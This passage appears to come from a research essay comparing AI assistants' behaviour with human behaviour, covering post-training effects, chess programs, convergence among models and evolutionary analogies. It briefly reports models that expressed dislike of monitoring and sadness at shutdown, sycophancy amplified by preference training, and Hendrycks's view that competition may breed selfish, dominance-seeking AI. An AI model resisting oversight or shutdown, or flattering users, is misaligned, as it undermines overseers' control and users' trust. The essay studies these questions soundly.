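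Binz and colleagues found that describing participants to the models made almost no difference to predictions, which counts slightly against the argument from text. If a model predicts writing by inferring who the author is, such a description should help. But adding short interviews with details such as age, gender, nationality and education had effects ranging only from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. The likely reason is that the models already had a record of what the participant had done earlier in the experiment, which probably reveals more than those details do.

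### Bluffing and retaliation

Some human habits are more useful in an assistant than others, so an average over hundreds of experiments may hide opposite effects. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found such effects in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted people's decisions in games. In one game, a buyer decided over twenty rounds whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, regardless of the product's quality. In others, people haggled over a price or divided a sum of money that shrank as they bargained.

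| Kind of decision | Comparisons the base model won | Comparisons the post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a possibly dishonest seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Simple two-player games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Simple two-player games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won easily when the players had a history together. From the second round of bargaining onwards, they won by 82 to 4. In the first round, before anyone had a reason to feel cheated, the post-trained models won by 61 to 32.

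Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model from how people behave towards how people think they should behave. In a single game, people often behave much as they think they should, but over several rounds they bluff, bear grudges and punish one another. The evidence is limited because the human players faced language models, though nobody told them so for certain, and because all the tested models were open. The lottery result also differs from that of Binz and colleagues, who found some loss in every domain, including risky choices. The two results may still be compatible, because the teams scored the models differently and Psych-201 includes each participant's earlier choices.

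To explain the pattern, Shapira and colleagues use a formula for the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning that rewards good replies but also penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point:

P_after(reply) ∝ P_before(reply) × exp(r / β),

where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old habits. Suppose a base model retaliates against a cheat 40% of the time and forgives 60% of the time. If raters score forgiveness 2 points higher and β is 1, the odds in favour of forgiveness rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11. The model now retaliates only 8% of the time.

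Real training only approximates this formula, in which human text sets the starting probabilities and rewards raise or lower them. Under the formula, a habit that raters neither like nor dislike stays about as common as it was, and one with a starting probability of zero can never appear.

The last point may be too strict for real models. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches models much that is new. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

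### Prose that people seldom write

Post-training also makes models write less like people. For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues used 12,000 human texts, including podcasts, novels and academic articles. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked it for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next.

The Llama 3 base models used most grammatical features at nearly human rates. The instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o tended to write dense prose full of abstract nouns. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word turned up in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre. Larger models had much the same quirks as smaller ones, so the quirks probably don't come from a lack of ability.

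Base models have their own oddities, and one repeated the name Deborah 308 times in a single document. But other studies also found that base models write more like humans. A Llama 3.1 base model came closest to human style overall in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models generally matched human style better in both English and Czech.

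These models are old by now, but newer ones still seem to write impersonally. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini cut the number of pronouns in people's essays by 61%, including many uses of "I" and "my". The study didn't compare GPT-5 mini with a base model, so it can't show that post-training caused the drop.

Reinhart and colleagues couldn't identify what in post-training causes the change, because developers don't publish enough about it. Raters may prefer polished prose to the way people usually write. If so, selection for usefulness would be working as the critic supposes, and it would be making the models less human-like.

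### Training for likeness itself

Post-training doesn't have to make a model less humanlike. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices of about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, and called the result Centaur. The training added new parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original number. The loss was computed only on the tokens that recorded participants' responses, so learning to complete the instructions didn't lower it.

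For participants it had not seen, Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for the original Llama (average scores of 0.44 and 0.58, where lower is better). Its predictions also improved on unfamiliar tasks, such as a magic-carpet version of a training experiment about spaceships looking for treasure. They improved on logical reasoning too, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

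In later tests on new tasks from Psych-201, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than it had before its extra training, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. That gain is twice the size of the loss from reasoning training. So the loss in ordinary assistants comes from what developers reward, not from post-training itself. Developers can train a model to choose as people do, but that is a different goal from training it to be helpful.

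Developers can also train a model to talk about feelings. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, wrote 100 questions, such as whether the model fears death or wants to go on existing. They used 90 of them to train five small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and rewarded answers that expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. An unmodified copy of each model scored the answers. They trained other copies with the rewards reversed, to make them more machine-like.

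The first set of models expressed feelings more strongly. Compared with the reversed copies, they were less inclined to give in to a user's mistaken opinion, but worse at answering questions truthfully. The experiment shows that how strongly a model expresses feelings depends heavily on the developer's choice, though it isn't surprising that a model rewarded for claiming to fear death does so. Ishikawa and colleagues argue that ordinary post-training suppresses such claims, and cite rules by Glaese and colleagues (2022) against an AI claiming to have feelings, preferences or opinions.

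Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models on text containing claims to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for lasting memory, none of which appeared in the training text. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models. Training for one trait also produced several others, which is what we would expect if the argument from text is right.

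### The default and the design

These comparisons support Anthropic's claim that human-like behaviour is the default, at least for choices and prose. Before a model is trained to be useful, it already resembles people in both respects, usually more closely than the assistant does.

Anthropic also shapes Claude's particular character on purpose, which is separate from a default tendency to resemble people in general. This design makes Claude more like people in some ways, such as its warmth, and less like them in others. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants Claude to have, as partly an attempt to create a new archetype for an AI. Some of the traits they discuss for such a character are unhuman, including comfort with being switched off, an ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, and ease about having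 no lasting memory.

The emotions an assistant expresses depend heavily on how its developer trains it. Marks and colleagues say a developer could train an assistant to show no emotion, train it to express emotion in whatever way users like best, intervene as little as possible, or give it a stock answer explaining that its status is uncertain. The second option is closest to training for usefulness, and their example is an assistant that is always eager to help and never frustrated with anyone. If users' preferences had shaped assistants' emotions, we would expect assistants to be constantly cheerful rather than to express frustration after repeated failures.

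Leaving an assistant's emotional expression untrained wouldn't show how it behaves without developers' influence either. Marks and colleagues expect such an assistant to copy earlier AI assistants in particular, and pre-training text now contains many conversations with chatbots whose manner developers had already adjusted. A new base model may therefore pick up an older assistant's warmth before anyone rewards it for being warm.

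### Traits that get in the way

Traits that make an assistant less useful are the hardest to explain by selection for usefulness. For example, rewards for playing well should have made Gemini's panic in *Pokémon* rarer.

A harmful trait can be a by-product of a useful one. Suppose that a base model persists with a hard programming task 20% of the time and otherwise gives up. It sounds frustrated in 30% of the attempts where it persists and 10% of those where it gives up, or 14% overall. Developers then reward persistence until the model persists 90% of the time. If nothing else changes, it will sound frustrated in 28% of its attempts, twice as often as before, even though the developers never rewarded frustration.

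These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. The reply is more convincing, however, for a harmless by-product, such as a sigh, than for a damaging one, such as a panic that ruins the game. Suppose frustrated attempts fail more often and so score 1 point lower on average, with β again equal to 1. By the formula for reinforcement learning, the frustrated share of persistent attempts would then fall from 30% to about 14%, because training would favour calm persistence.

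Panic could still survive if training seldom included anything like a long dungeon with a team of creatures close to fainting. That seems quite likely, but then rewards merely failed to remove the panic rather than producing it.

The by-product reply also works only if persistence and frustration go together. A program can retry a failed download a thousand times without showing frustration, so even when selection makes frustration more common, we still need human text to explain why frustration is the by-product.

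### Which traits usefulness adds

Flattery supports the critic's argument better. Sharma and colleagues traced assistants' sycophancy partly to human raters' preference for answers that agreed with them, and Hong and colleagues (2025) found that post-training to suit human preferences amplified it. Ishikawa and colleagues cite both studies. Telling people what they want to hear is a very human habit, and selection by users seems to strengthen it directly. The same is probably true of warmth, though developers also train warmth on purpose.

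The evidence is mixed on whether post-training adds or removes errors of judgement. Itzhak and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that instruction tuning introduced some cognitive biases that the base models lacked. But earlier studies discussed by Binz and colleagues found human-like biases in early language models and more rational behaviour in later ones with heavier post-training. The effect probably differs between biases, because raters may reward some of them and tests of correct reasoning will penalise others.

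Post-training also seems to give an assistant settled preferences, as the coin-flip experiment suggested. Stable likes and dislikes are a human-like trait, even if they make a model worse at predicting coin flips. This supports the idea that training turns a model that imitates many people into one consistent character. An average over Psych-201 would miss this added trait.

So the critic can explain warmth and flattery well, but not retaliation, ordinary prose and human patterns of choice, which training for usefulness tends to reduce. Human text explains frustration and panic better than training for usefulness does, but the evidence for this is still indirect. A more direct test would be to give a base model and its finished assistant the same long record of failed programming attempts, and count how often each continued with a complaint. If the base model complained more when writing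 as a programmer, post-training would have been suppressing the trait. If only the assistant complained, the critic's case would be much stronger.

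## Whether human-level ability or human data produces the likeness

We may not need human text or training for usefulness to explain why models make human-like mistakes. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* attributes these mistakes mainly to ability. Language models in 2023 were often about as good at predicting the next token as a person who is rushing or half paying attention, and two systems of similar ability will sometimes make similar mistakes. Some tasks also have no right answer. For example, the post examines a model's guesses about what came next in a transcript of a programming session that no working interpreter could have produced. A programmer might make the same guess for entirely different reasons.

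Equal ability explains less than it seems to, however. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. That tells us they both got 20 wrong, but not that they got the same 20 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 4. A measure called error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take from earlier work on image recognition, allows for this:

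k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their mistakes were independent. Here c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If the person and the model in fact share 12 mistakes, c_obs is 0.84 and k is 0.5. Equal ability on its own predicts a k of 0.

Even a high k could just mean that some questions are hard for almost anyone. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) partly addresses this by changing one word of a question at a time. Both people and models could complete a problem in which soup gets warmer, but they did worse when the soup was on the table and the answer was "colder". For 15 of 22 combinations of topic and format, the answers of a small model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with individual people's answers as strongly as people's answers did with one another. Equal ability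 alone is unlikely to explain why the same change of wording made both people and models do worse.

A commenter on the 2023 post distinguished two other explanations. Models might make careless mistakes like ours because they learned from text that contains them, or because a network making a quick guess works much like a brain making one. To tell which, the commenter suggested training people and a new network on a partly predictable sequence that no human had produced, then comparing their mistakes. The post's author doubted that comparing mistakes could decide between the explanations unless someone also examined the mechanisms behind them.

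### Chess players and chess programs

Chess allows a cleaner test of whether programs with the same ability as humans also play like them. Developers can make programs of almost any strength, with or without training them on human games, and websites have records of the moves that players of known strength made in millions of positions.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used games from the free chess site Lichess. They collected about 500,000 positions for each of nine rating levels from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average is about 1500) and counted how often a program chose the move the human had played. They left out the first few moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

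"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" tested how often weakened versions of two strong chess programs chose the same moves as human players. Stockfish, a traditional chess engine, was limited in how far ahead it could look. Leela, a neural network that learns by playing against itself, was represented by versions from earlier in its training. Stockfish matched 33 to 41% of human moves, and Leela matched at most 46%. The paper also introduced Maia, a set of networks based on Leela's design, each trained on 12 million human games at one skill level. The best of these matched almost 53%.

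Every version of Stockfish matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, and the strongest version was the best at predicting even a fairly weak player. If equal ability led to human-like choices, a weakened engine should instead match players of its own strength best. Each Maia network did best on players close to the level it had learned from. The most important result here is that Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did. A weakened engine makes different mistakes from those weak players make.

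Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, repeated the comparison with three groups of players and a new network that covers all levels.

| Program | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, the deepest search tested | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, the version that matched best | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Maia, from games by players rated about 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
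| Maia, from games by players rated about 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Leela matched the masters better than the version of Maia trained on players rated about 1100. Human data makes a program resemble the people who produced it, and beginners play quite differently from masters.

The table also partly supports the ability explanation. A position often allows about thirty legal moves, so a program that chose at random would match the human move only a few percent of the time. Leela, which has never seen a human game, closes most of the gap between that rate and Maia's score, because many positions have one plainly best move that anyone who plays well will find. A program can therefore match people's good choices without human data, which matters more for matching their bad ones.

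The clearest comparison comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which trained one new network design on human games and, separately, on games that engines had played against themselves. Training it on human games produced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves. *Matilda* (2026), a later chess paper, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. When trained on the engine games, the design made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments. The same kind of network can play like a person or far better than any person, depending on its training data.

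Monroe and colleagues also report results for GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, which matched 53.7% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-3.5 was given the earlier moves and Maia-2 only the current position. Still, it shows that a language model can predict human choices in chess about as well as a program built to do so.

These findings are consistent with the 2023 post's main claim that a system can predict a process without resembling it inside, and Maia is good evidence for it. Human players look ahead at least some of the time, but Maia chooses moves without any search, and adding search lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The post is less convincing about why humans and AI systems make the same mistakes, because in chess, at least, those shared mistakes come mostly from human data.

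### A model trained by aliens

Leela is a sort of alien, because it learned chess without learning from humans. The 2023 post describes a hypothetical language model that aliens have trained on their own civilisation's internet, and raises the question of whether it would be more like the aliens or more like our language models. The LessWrong critic's bet is based on this thought experiment. The critic expects the alien-trained model to have more in common with our models than our models have with us.

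Some of the critic's reasons concern the machine: our models tend to write whole files in one pass, work without tiring and forget earlier sessions because they produce text one token at a time on a computer, whatever the text is about. The critic's other reasons concern the data. Mathematics and chemistry are the same on every planet, and any creatures that evolved in this universe probably have a good deal in common, so alien text might teach a model much of what human text does.

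The participant who took the other side replied that what a network learns depends on its data. Researchers can train a network to fit randomly assigned labels, but it learns something useful about new examples only when the labels are real. A model trained on text written by Klingons, the *Star Trek* aliens discussed in this exchange, would know about vinegar and baking soda but not about human responses to moral dilemmas. The participant also pointed to the training method in which a language model judges replies against written principles. This works because the judging model has learned what people mean by words like "harmful". If it were as alien as the critic suggests, it is hard to see why training on its judgments should produce a model that suits us.

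The critic could answer that predicting human moral judgements isn't the same as sharing them, a point the other participant agreed with. But a developer can use the predictions to shape the model's behaviour, for example by training it to do what it predicts a decent person would do. Its behaviour would then depend on facts about humans that a Klingon-trained model had never learned.

Who wins the bet depends on which features we count.

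| Feature | Shared by an alien-trained model and ours? | Shared by our models and us? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a long file in one pass | Probably | No |
| Never gets tired | Probably | No |
| Starts each session without memories | Probably | No |
| Knows how vinegar reacts with baking soda | Probably | Yes |
| Can tell what people would think of a lie | Probably not | Mostly |
| Writes like a frustrated person after failing | Only if the aliens do | Sometimes |

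The rows favor the critic three to two, but adding rows could change that count. Features like the one in the last row astonished Marks and colleagues, and the critic makes an exception for them, saying the alien model would share almost every aspect of being a language model with ours "aside from (maybe / arguably) the human-like behaviors". So someone could accept the bet and still think that human text explains the frustration.

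### Whether models are more like each other

Nobody has an alien internet to train on, but researchers can measure whether today's models are more like one another than people are.

For *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 102 people and 22 language models standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a common object like a fork. The models' answers were at least as original as people's when judged one at a time. But they resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even when the models came from different developers. In this case, models with ability similar to people's did not give similarly varied answers.

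*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that received more attention, but its evidence is weaker. It put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models described it as a river. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

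*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jiang and colleagues never collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows how similar people's answers would be. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, which are bound to look different. Answers to the same request score above 0.8 for similarity in 20 to 32% of cases even when they express different ideas. The original answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remained after allowing for this. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river in 80.5% of their own models' metaphors, so they don't deny that models repeat themselves.

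*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models with human readers on 120 web pages. The readers had highlighted sentences for their own purposes, and the models ranked each page's sentences by importance. On a typical page of 70 sentences, where each reader or model picks 14, two readers had 4.1 picks in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because readers and models both favor short sentences near the top of the page. After the researchers adjusted for position and length, the two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than chance would predict, and the two models shared 2.8 more.

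Those two models are an unusually close pair. Across all pairs of models, the median agreement was 2.3 times that of two readers, and the smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did. The models were also given the same instruction, whereas one reader may have been looking for a recipe and another for a quotation. Selecting the models' sentences in the same way as the readers' halved the gap.

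Models might agree with each other more than people do simply because they pick the most popular human choice. Suppose 60% of chess players choose one move in a position, 25% choose another and 15% a third. Two players will choose the same move about 45% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). Two programs that always choose the most popular move will agree every time, but each will match a randomly chosen player only 60% of the time.

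This may be why the critic's bet seems to succeed in chess. The strongest Leela, which learned by playing itself, and the Maia trained on games by players rated 1900 chose the same move in 63% of positions, although neither matched human players at any level more than 53% of the time. But Stockfish, which is built differently from both, also agreed with that Maia slightly more often than it matched people. So the agreement probably comes less from being neural networks than from consistently choosing one move where people vary.

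A tendency to pick popular answers doesn't explain the highlighting results so well. A program that always names the popular answer should agree with people more than they agree with one another, as in the example, where it matches 60% of players and they match each other 45% of the time. But none of the 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Even perfect knowledge of what the other readers had marked would have gained only 0.8 sentences, far fewer than the 2.8 that the two leading models shared, so those two models must have agreed partly on sentences that readers don't especially favour.

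In two other studies, models also agreed with one another more than with people. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), models chose the funniest card in each round of a party game. They agreed with one another in 21 to 45% of rounds but with people in only 13 to 18%. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled what had gone wrong for students in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. Their agreement was about 0.77 with one another and between 0.52 and 0.60 with human experts' consensus labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Taking a majority vote among the models didn't improve agreement with the experts.

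Models also share mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Their measure improves on error consistency by taking into account whether two models give the same wrong answer. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is evidence that equal ability isn't enough to produce similar mistakes, because the models within each group were about equally able, but those in the weaker groups made more varied mistakes.

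*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. It also found two models from different companies that gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. The companies had announced no connection between them, but the result raises the possibility of one.

The critic is therefore probably right that many of the choices today's models make are more like one another's than like ours. But these models learned from much the same human text, and some may have learned from one another's output, which Jiang and colleagues mention as a possible cause. The likeness among models would support the bet about aliens only if it persisted in models trained on different data, and none of these studies of language models varied the training data.

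### Shared ways of representing the world

Convergence would be more likely if the world itself led learners to the same ideas. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Images and text are different projections of the same world, like two shadows of one object, so a network that learns enough from either should recover similar structure.

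Researchers test this by checking whether two networks treat the same things as similar. For example, if one network's internal activity for "violin" is closer to its activity for "cello" than for "bucket", they check whether the same is true in the other. Huh and colleagues report that this agreement grows as models get larger and learn from more varied data.

If the hypothesis is right, a Klingon-trained model and ours would represent chemistry in much the same way, as the critic expects. But people and Klingons also learn about the world from evidence, so the hypothesis implies that our models would become more like us too. It gives no reason to expect machines to resemble one another more than they resemble their makers. It also gives no reason to expect the two models to agree on moral dilemmas, because the reality behind Klingon text includes Klingons and their values.

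*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement between networks may be spurious, since there are ever more possible correlations to find. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations line up but sees no reason to conclude that they have uncovered a deeper reality. The weaker claim that representations line up is enough for the present dispute. Networks would agree whether they had found the structure of the world or the structure of what people write about it. Only the second explanation gives human text a special role, but comparing models that all learned from human sources can't show which explanation is right.

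*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains also share the common representation, larger and more capable models should match brain activity more closely. Researchers typically measure this match by giving the same sentences to a model and to people in a brain scanner, then testing whether the model's internal activity predicts the brain's.

A commenter on the 2023 post listed more than a dozen such papers as evidence that language models aren't very alien. The post's author replied that the papers concern the parts of the brain that process language, while the post was about human thought as a whole. That seems a fair answer. A network's activity might line up with a brain's because both represent that a sentence is about food, but that wouldn't explain why Claude sounds frustrated when a program won't run.

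### Systems that are better than people

The critic's argument relied on assistants having roughly human ability. That is less true now, since the leading models of 2026 are better than most people at a lot of mathematics and programming. If equal ability produced the likeness, the likeness should be fading in areas where models have become better than people.

A chess program can still choose many of the moves people choose after it surpasses them. The strongest version of Leela in the 2020 study was well beyond any human player, yet it matched 46% of human moves at best, compared with 26% for the weakest version. As a program improves, it makes fewer blunders of its own and finds more of the good moves that people also find, but it can't match people's blunders unless it has learned from human play.

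The highlighting study found something similar for language models. Two models from 2024 typically agreed with each other only a little more than two readers did, but two from 2026 agreed more than four times as much as readers. The models' agreement with readers rose almost as quickly until it reached the level at which readers agree with one another, then stopped rising. Nakayashiki and Watanabe checked this on four models released after they had finished their analysis, and none exceeded the human level. Greater ability made the models much more like one another without making them less like readers. Binz and colleagues' results point the other way, since the gap between base models and assistants widened in newer Qwen models, but that gap measures the effect of post-training, not of ability.

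How a model comes to outperform people may affect its likeness to them more than the fact that it does. Leela did so by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Language models start from human text, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes their training a little more like Leela's, because a program is scored on whether it runs, even if no person would have written it that way. If developers come to rely mostly on such training, models' human habits could weaken even in tasks where they are no better than people. Someone could test this by comparing two equally able models, one that owed its ability mostly to more human text and the other mostly to reinforcement learning. If human data is responsible for the likeness, the first should make more of the mistakes people make.

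## What evolutionary comparisons explain

The LessWrong critic thought that AI assistants sometimes behave like creatures that evolved by natural selection, which include humans but might also include aliens and some animals. The critic therefore considered "human-like" too narrow a description.

Some of the documented behaviour fits this description. Claude keeps trying to fix a program after several failures, and an animal that gave up on food after one failed hunt would soon starve. When Claude Opus 4 could end conversations, it tended to leave the ones that involved harmful requests, which is a little like an animal avoiding a threat. Other documented behaviour resembles only that of people, such as mentioning ancestors or promising to turn up in a blazer.

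The blazer is evidence for human text in particular. Persistence doesn't support the critic's broader description, because people are persistent too and write about it. The critic would need a trait that many evolved creatures share and that a model couldn't have picked up from human writing. Leela, the chess program that learned without human games, may come closest, since it protects its king from attack, but any program that plays chess well has to do that. Avoiding threats may be typical of anything that pursues a goal, whether or not it evolved.

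Eating, resting and reproducing are among the traits that animals share most widely. If assistants resembled evolved creatures in general, we might expect these traits to be the most obvious, but assistants don't get tired, and they talk about their clothes as humans do. The critic could reply that the likeness should appear only where it is useful or sensible for a chatbot, and sleep is neither. That is reasonable, but then usefulness explains the likeness, and evolution adds little unless training is itself a kind of evolution.

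### Three processes called selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents that do well at this tend to have offspring that do well too. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

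Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would satisfy the conditions, which don't require genes. Individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

Even bare molecules can evolve. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. With a substance present that interfered with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would be the majority after 41 minutes.

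These molecules met all three conditions, but nobody would call them frightened or persistent. Animals became fearful because the fearless ones were more likely to die before they bred. So even if AI systems evolve by natural selection, we have no reason to expect them to behave like animals until we know what helps them survive.

In AI, people use the word "selection" for at least three processes.

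| Process | What differs | What survives | What the next round inherits | Meets the three conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent adjusts one network | No rival networks exist | The adjusted network | All its parameters | No |
| Developers choose among training runs and releases | Data, methods and the resulting models | Models that do well in tests | Methods, data and sometimes parameters | Loosely |
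| Users and markets choose among products | Abilities and manners | Products that attract users and money | Features that companies copy, and text that enters later training | Yes, if popular traits reach later models |

*Grades of Organization and the Units of Selection Controversy* observes that natural selection requires alternatives because it "chooses" between them. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a single network throughout training.

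Reinforcement learning is a little closer to evolution. If we treat the model's replies as individuals, they vary, some do better than others, and later replies resemble the successful ones. But the same network writes all the replies, so one reply doesn't produce another as a parent produces offspring.

Developers' choices are more like breeding. A company might train several versions of a model, release the best one and reuse its training recipe. The recipe can be a form of inheritance, but developers usually change many other things before they train the next model. If those changes remove whatever made the last one successful, the third condition fails.

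Users' choices only filter finished products unless later models inherit the popular traits. *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* describes how this might happen. People post assistants' output online, along with blog posts about the conversations, and developers train later models on this text. Characters that hold people's attention therefore have an advantage. In this case the character itself evolves, and it can pass from one company's model to another's.

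In a hypothetical example, people are three times as likely to post a conversation with a melodramatic assistant as one with a calm assistant, and each new generation of models adopts the two manners in proportion to the posts. A melodramatic manner that starts in 1% of conversations will appear in 45% of them after four generations. The manner can spread this way without anyone, including the character, wanting it to. However, real models don't copy posts in fixed proportions, and developers can filter the training text or train the melodrama out.

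Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin gives the example of genes in house mice that get into more than their share of successful sperm but kill or sterilise mice that inherit two copies. An assistant's manner could likewise spread through online text while developers keep training against it.

*The Selfish Machine* reports Hendrycks's view that competition among corporations and militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection. He expects this to make them selfish and hungry for dominance, like other evolved creatures. The first claim is plausible under the three conditions, but the second depends on whether selfish systems do better. People have bred dogs for thousands of years and mostly kept the ones that did what people wanted. Competition could similarly favour obedient AI systems, unless buyers can't detect selfishness, or they find that ruthless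 systems win. Hendrycks's prediction is about where competition leads, so it doesn't explain why an assistant sighs at a programming error today.

### The case for treating training as evolution

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that even the training of a single network is evolution. They are responding to researchers who claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with a universal grammar, because the models master language without one. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that training a model is comparable to the evolution that gave children their capacity for language, not to a child's learning.

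They treat the set of all possible parameter settings as the population, each adjustment as a small mutation, and human text as the environment. Settings that predict the text badly die out. They compare later training on human ratings to sexual selection. To show that the scale of training is closer to evolution than to childhood, they estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, and illustrate the figure with an answer from ChatGPT.

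The comparison has some appeal because evolution and training both produce complicated abilities through many small changes, without anyone specifying how those abilities should work. A spider can build an excellent web without understanding engineering, and a model might use grammar well without understanding it. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also point out that a network doesn't begin as a blank slate, because its design limits what it can easily learn.

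But a set of possible settings isn't a population, because the network passes through only a tiny fraction of them, one at a time, and the others neither survive nor die. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro themselves define evolution as blind variation and environmental selection in populations across generations. Gradient descent isn't blind, since it calculates each change from the error it is meant to reduce.

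They also claim that a model goes through more generations of selection than life on Earth has. They put the number of parameter updates in the billions, but a line of bacteria that divided once a day for three billion years would go through about a trillion generations.

Even if we accept the comparison, it doesn't support the critic's idea about evolved creatures. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think language models have no survival instincts or desire to reproduce, because nothing in their environment requires either. On their account, models that write as though they had goals are only simulating them. A creature that evolved in text would be adapted to text, and its resemblance to animals would come from descriptions of animals in that text.

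### The case against borrowing lessons from evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a different use of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI systems' abilities that methods for keeping them safe would not keep up with. People who expect it often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a period that was very short by evolutionary standards.

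Pope argues that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Genes shape a brain, the brain learns for a lifetime, and death wipes out what it learned. At two updates a second, a conservative estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. In the same time, evolution makes one small change to the species. Human culture preserved some of this learning. Even if it preserved only one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Developers don't normally train a model for billions of steps, delete it and make one small change to the design, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

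To illustrate the mistake, Pope imagines a car company called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode.

The same reasoning applies to the likeness between AI assistants and humans. Fear helped animals live long enough to breed, but a language model doesn't acquire its habits by escaping from predators. If it writes like a frightened person, the cause must be something that happened to the model, such as training on frightened people's writing. Pope considers learning within a human lifetime a much more informative comparison than evolution for how AI systems acquire values. His view is closer to that of the persona theorists, who compare training an assistant to bringing up a child.

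*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard for using evolution to forecast AI progress is too strict. Pope concludes that we shouldn't cite evolution at all once we understand the mechanism behind the jump in human capabilities and see that it doesn't apply to AI. By that standard, we would have to discard most other historical comparisons, since the mechanisms rarely carry over exactly.

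Evolutionary comparisons are poor evidence that an assistant will have a particular trait, but they can suggest useful questions about where a trait came from. Biologists have long had to decide whether two species are alike because of shared ancestry or because they live in similar ways. We can ask much the same about assistants and people without assuming that training is natural selection.

### Inheritance and convergence

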